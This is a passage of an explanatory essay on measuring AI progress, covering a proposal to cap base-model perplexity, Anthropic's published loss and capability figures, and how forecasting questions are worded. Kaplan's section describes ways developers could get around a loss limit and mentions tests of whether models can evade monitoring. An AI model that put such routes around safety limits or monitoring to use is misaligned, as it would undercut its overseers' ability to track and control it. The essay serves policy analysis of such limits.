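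Model generations are even less reliable, since a company can give its next model any name. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in the quality of their pre-training, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is numbered a generation higher. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Pre-training then improved enormously between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

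### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a better measure of this kind, the perplexity of base models, which are models as they are after pre-training. He wants developers to report it and to adopt common limits based partly on it. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each token. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If it gives one correct token a probability of 0.8 and the next 0.2, the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.4, and the perplexity is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.48, and its loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2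 Astra corresponds to 2.14.

Pachocki trusts the measure because prediction and compression are equivalent. A program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, because it only has to record where its predictions were wrong. To predict that well, it must have learned a good deal about whatever the text describes. Perplexity also saturates more slowly than an exam, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may bring new risks.

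The trend in loss can also be used to estimate dates. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when its loss is between about 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. If the loss kept falling at its rate since February 2026, it would enter that range in about February 2027. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, it would take until spring 2028. These estimates don't show when any particular ability will arrive, and nobody has said which abilities the range is supposed to bring.

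Loss per token is difficult to compare between companies because their models cut text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and another into 80, and both give the whole passage the same probability. If the total loss is 80, it comes to 0.8 per token for the first model and 1.0 for the second, although they predict equally well. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz's post raises the possibility that the published figures do not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

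A model's loss can also fall without the model answering more questions correctly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* traces part of the problem to multiple-choice tests, where a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the right option and 25% to the most likely wrong one. If more training raises these to 35% and 40%, its loss on the right answer falls, but it now gets the question wrong.

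### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models alongside their capability scores. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's.

| Anthropic model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
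| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The top two rows support Kaplan, since the score rose by more than ten points while the loss stayed the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. The 2026 models fit Pachocki's view better. Among the seven in the table, a lower loss goes with a higher score in every case but one, the unreleased model from August. Loss was almost no guide to progress within the Sonnet family in 2024 and 2025, but it has since been a fairly good guide to the order of Anthropic's models.

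The capability gain that accompanies a given fall in loss keeps changing. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score rose 4.7 points as loss fell by 0.002. Between Fable 5.1 and the November model, it rose 11.7 points as loss fell by 0.023, so the gain per unit of loss was about a fifth as large. A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would therefore still be unsure of next year's capability.

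Kaplan's other objections are to setting a limit on loss. A developer could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it ends pre-training, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. By contrast, making a model look worse on a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. A limit on pre-training would also push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Ivanov's result for open-weight models, mentioned earlier, implies that such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

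机器之心 lists training with a different objective as one way around the limit. An example is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. A new design that never assigns probabilities to the next token would also avoid the limit, even if nobody built it for that purpose. It would have no comparable perplexity, so a forecast based on perplexity would miss it however much work it did. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would still work for an unfamiliar kind of system.

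### How the wording of a forecast decides the matter

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test against hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. In principle, a system of any design could qualify, whether or not it is a language model.

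The rules' one condition on construction is that the system must be unified, not a collection of specialised programs joined together. A language model that left building the model car to a separate robot-control program might fail this condition, even if it met every other requirement. The hospital's unfamiliar system would fail because a month of excellent programming does not meet the requirement to build a model car. Errors in MMLU put the 90% average only about three points below the practical maximum.

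A companion question about a weaker kind of general AI depends more on a system's history. It requires a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from a system trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. The condition is meant to rule out memorised answers. But a model trained on much of the internet has very likely been trained on more than ten, so on a strict reading it could fail to qualify even with full marks.

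Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two AI researchers, made a bet that depends only on descent from current models. Frankle wins if a transformer-like model still has the best results on most natural language processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise. Whether any AI can do a month's work doesn't affect the outcome. If a new design had taken over the benchmarks and also begun to run software projects unaided, Frankle would lose even though AI had advanced faster than almost anyone expected.

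The bet also needs a definition of "transformer-like." In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, a language model in which only one layer in eight uses attention. One could reasonably call it either a transformer with some parts replaced or a different design with some attention added.

Forecasters can avoid most of these arguments by asking about results and descent separately. They could first ask whether, by the end of 2029, any AI system will complete at least 40 of 50 unseen month-long software projects, with at most an hour of human help on each and at a lower cost than a human team. They could then ask whether the first system to do so started from the weights of a pre-trained language model.
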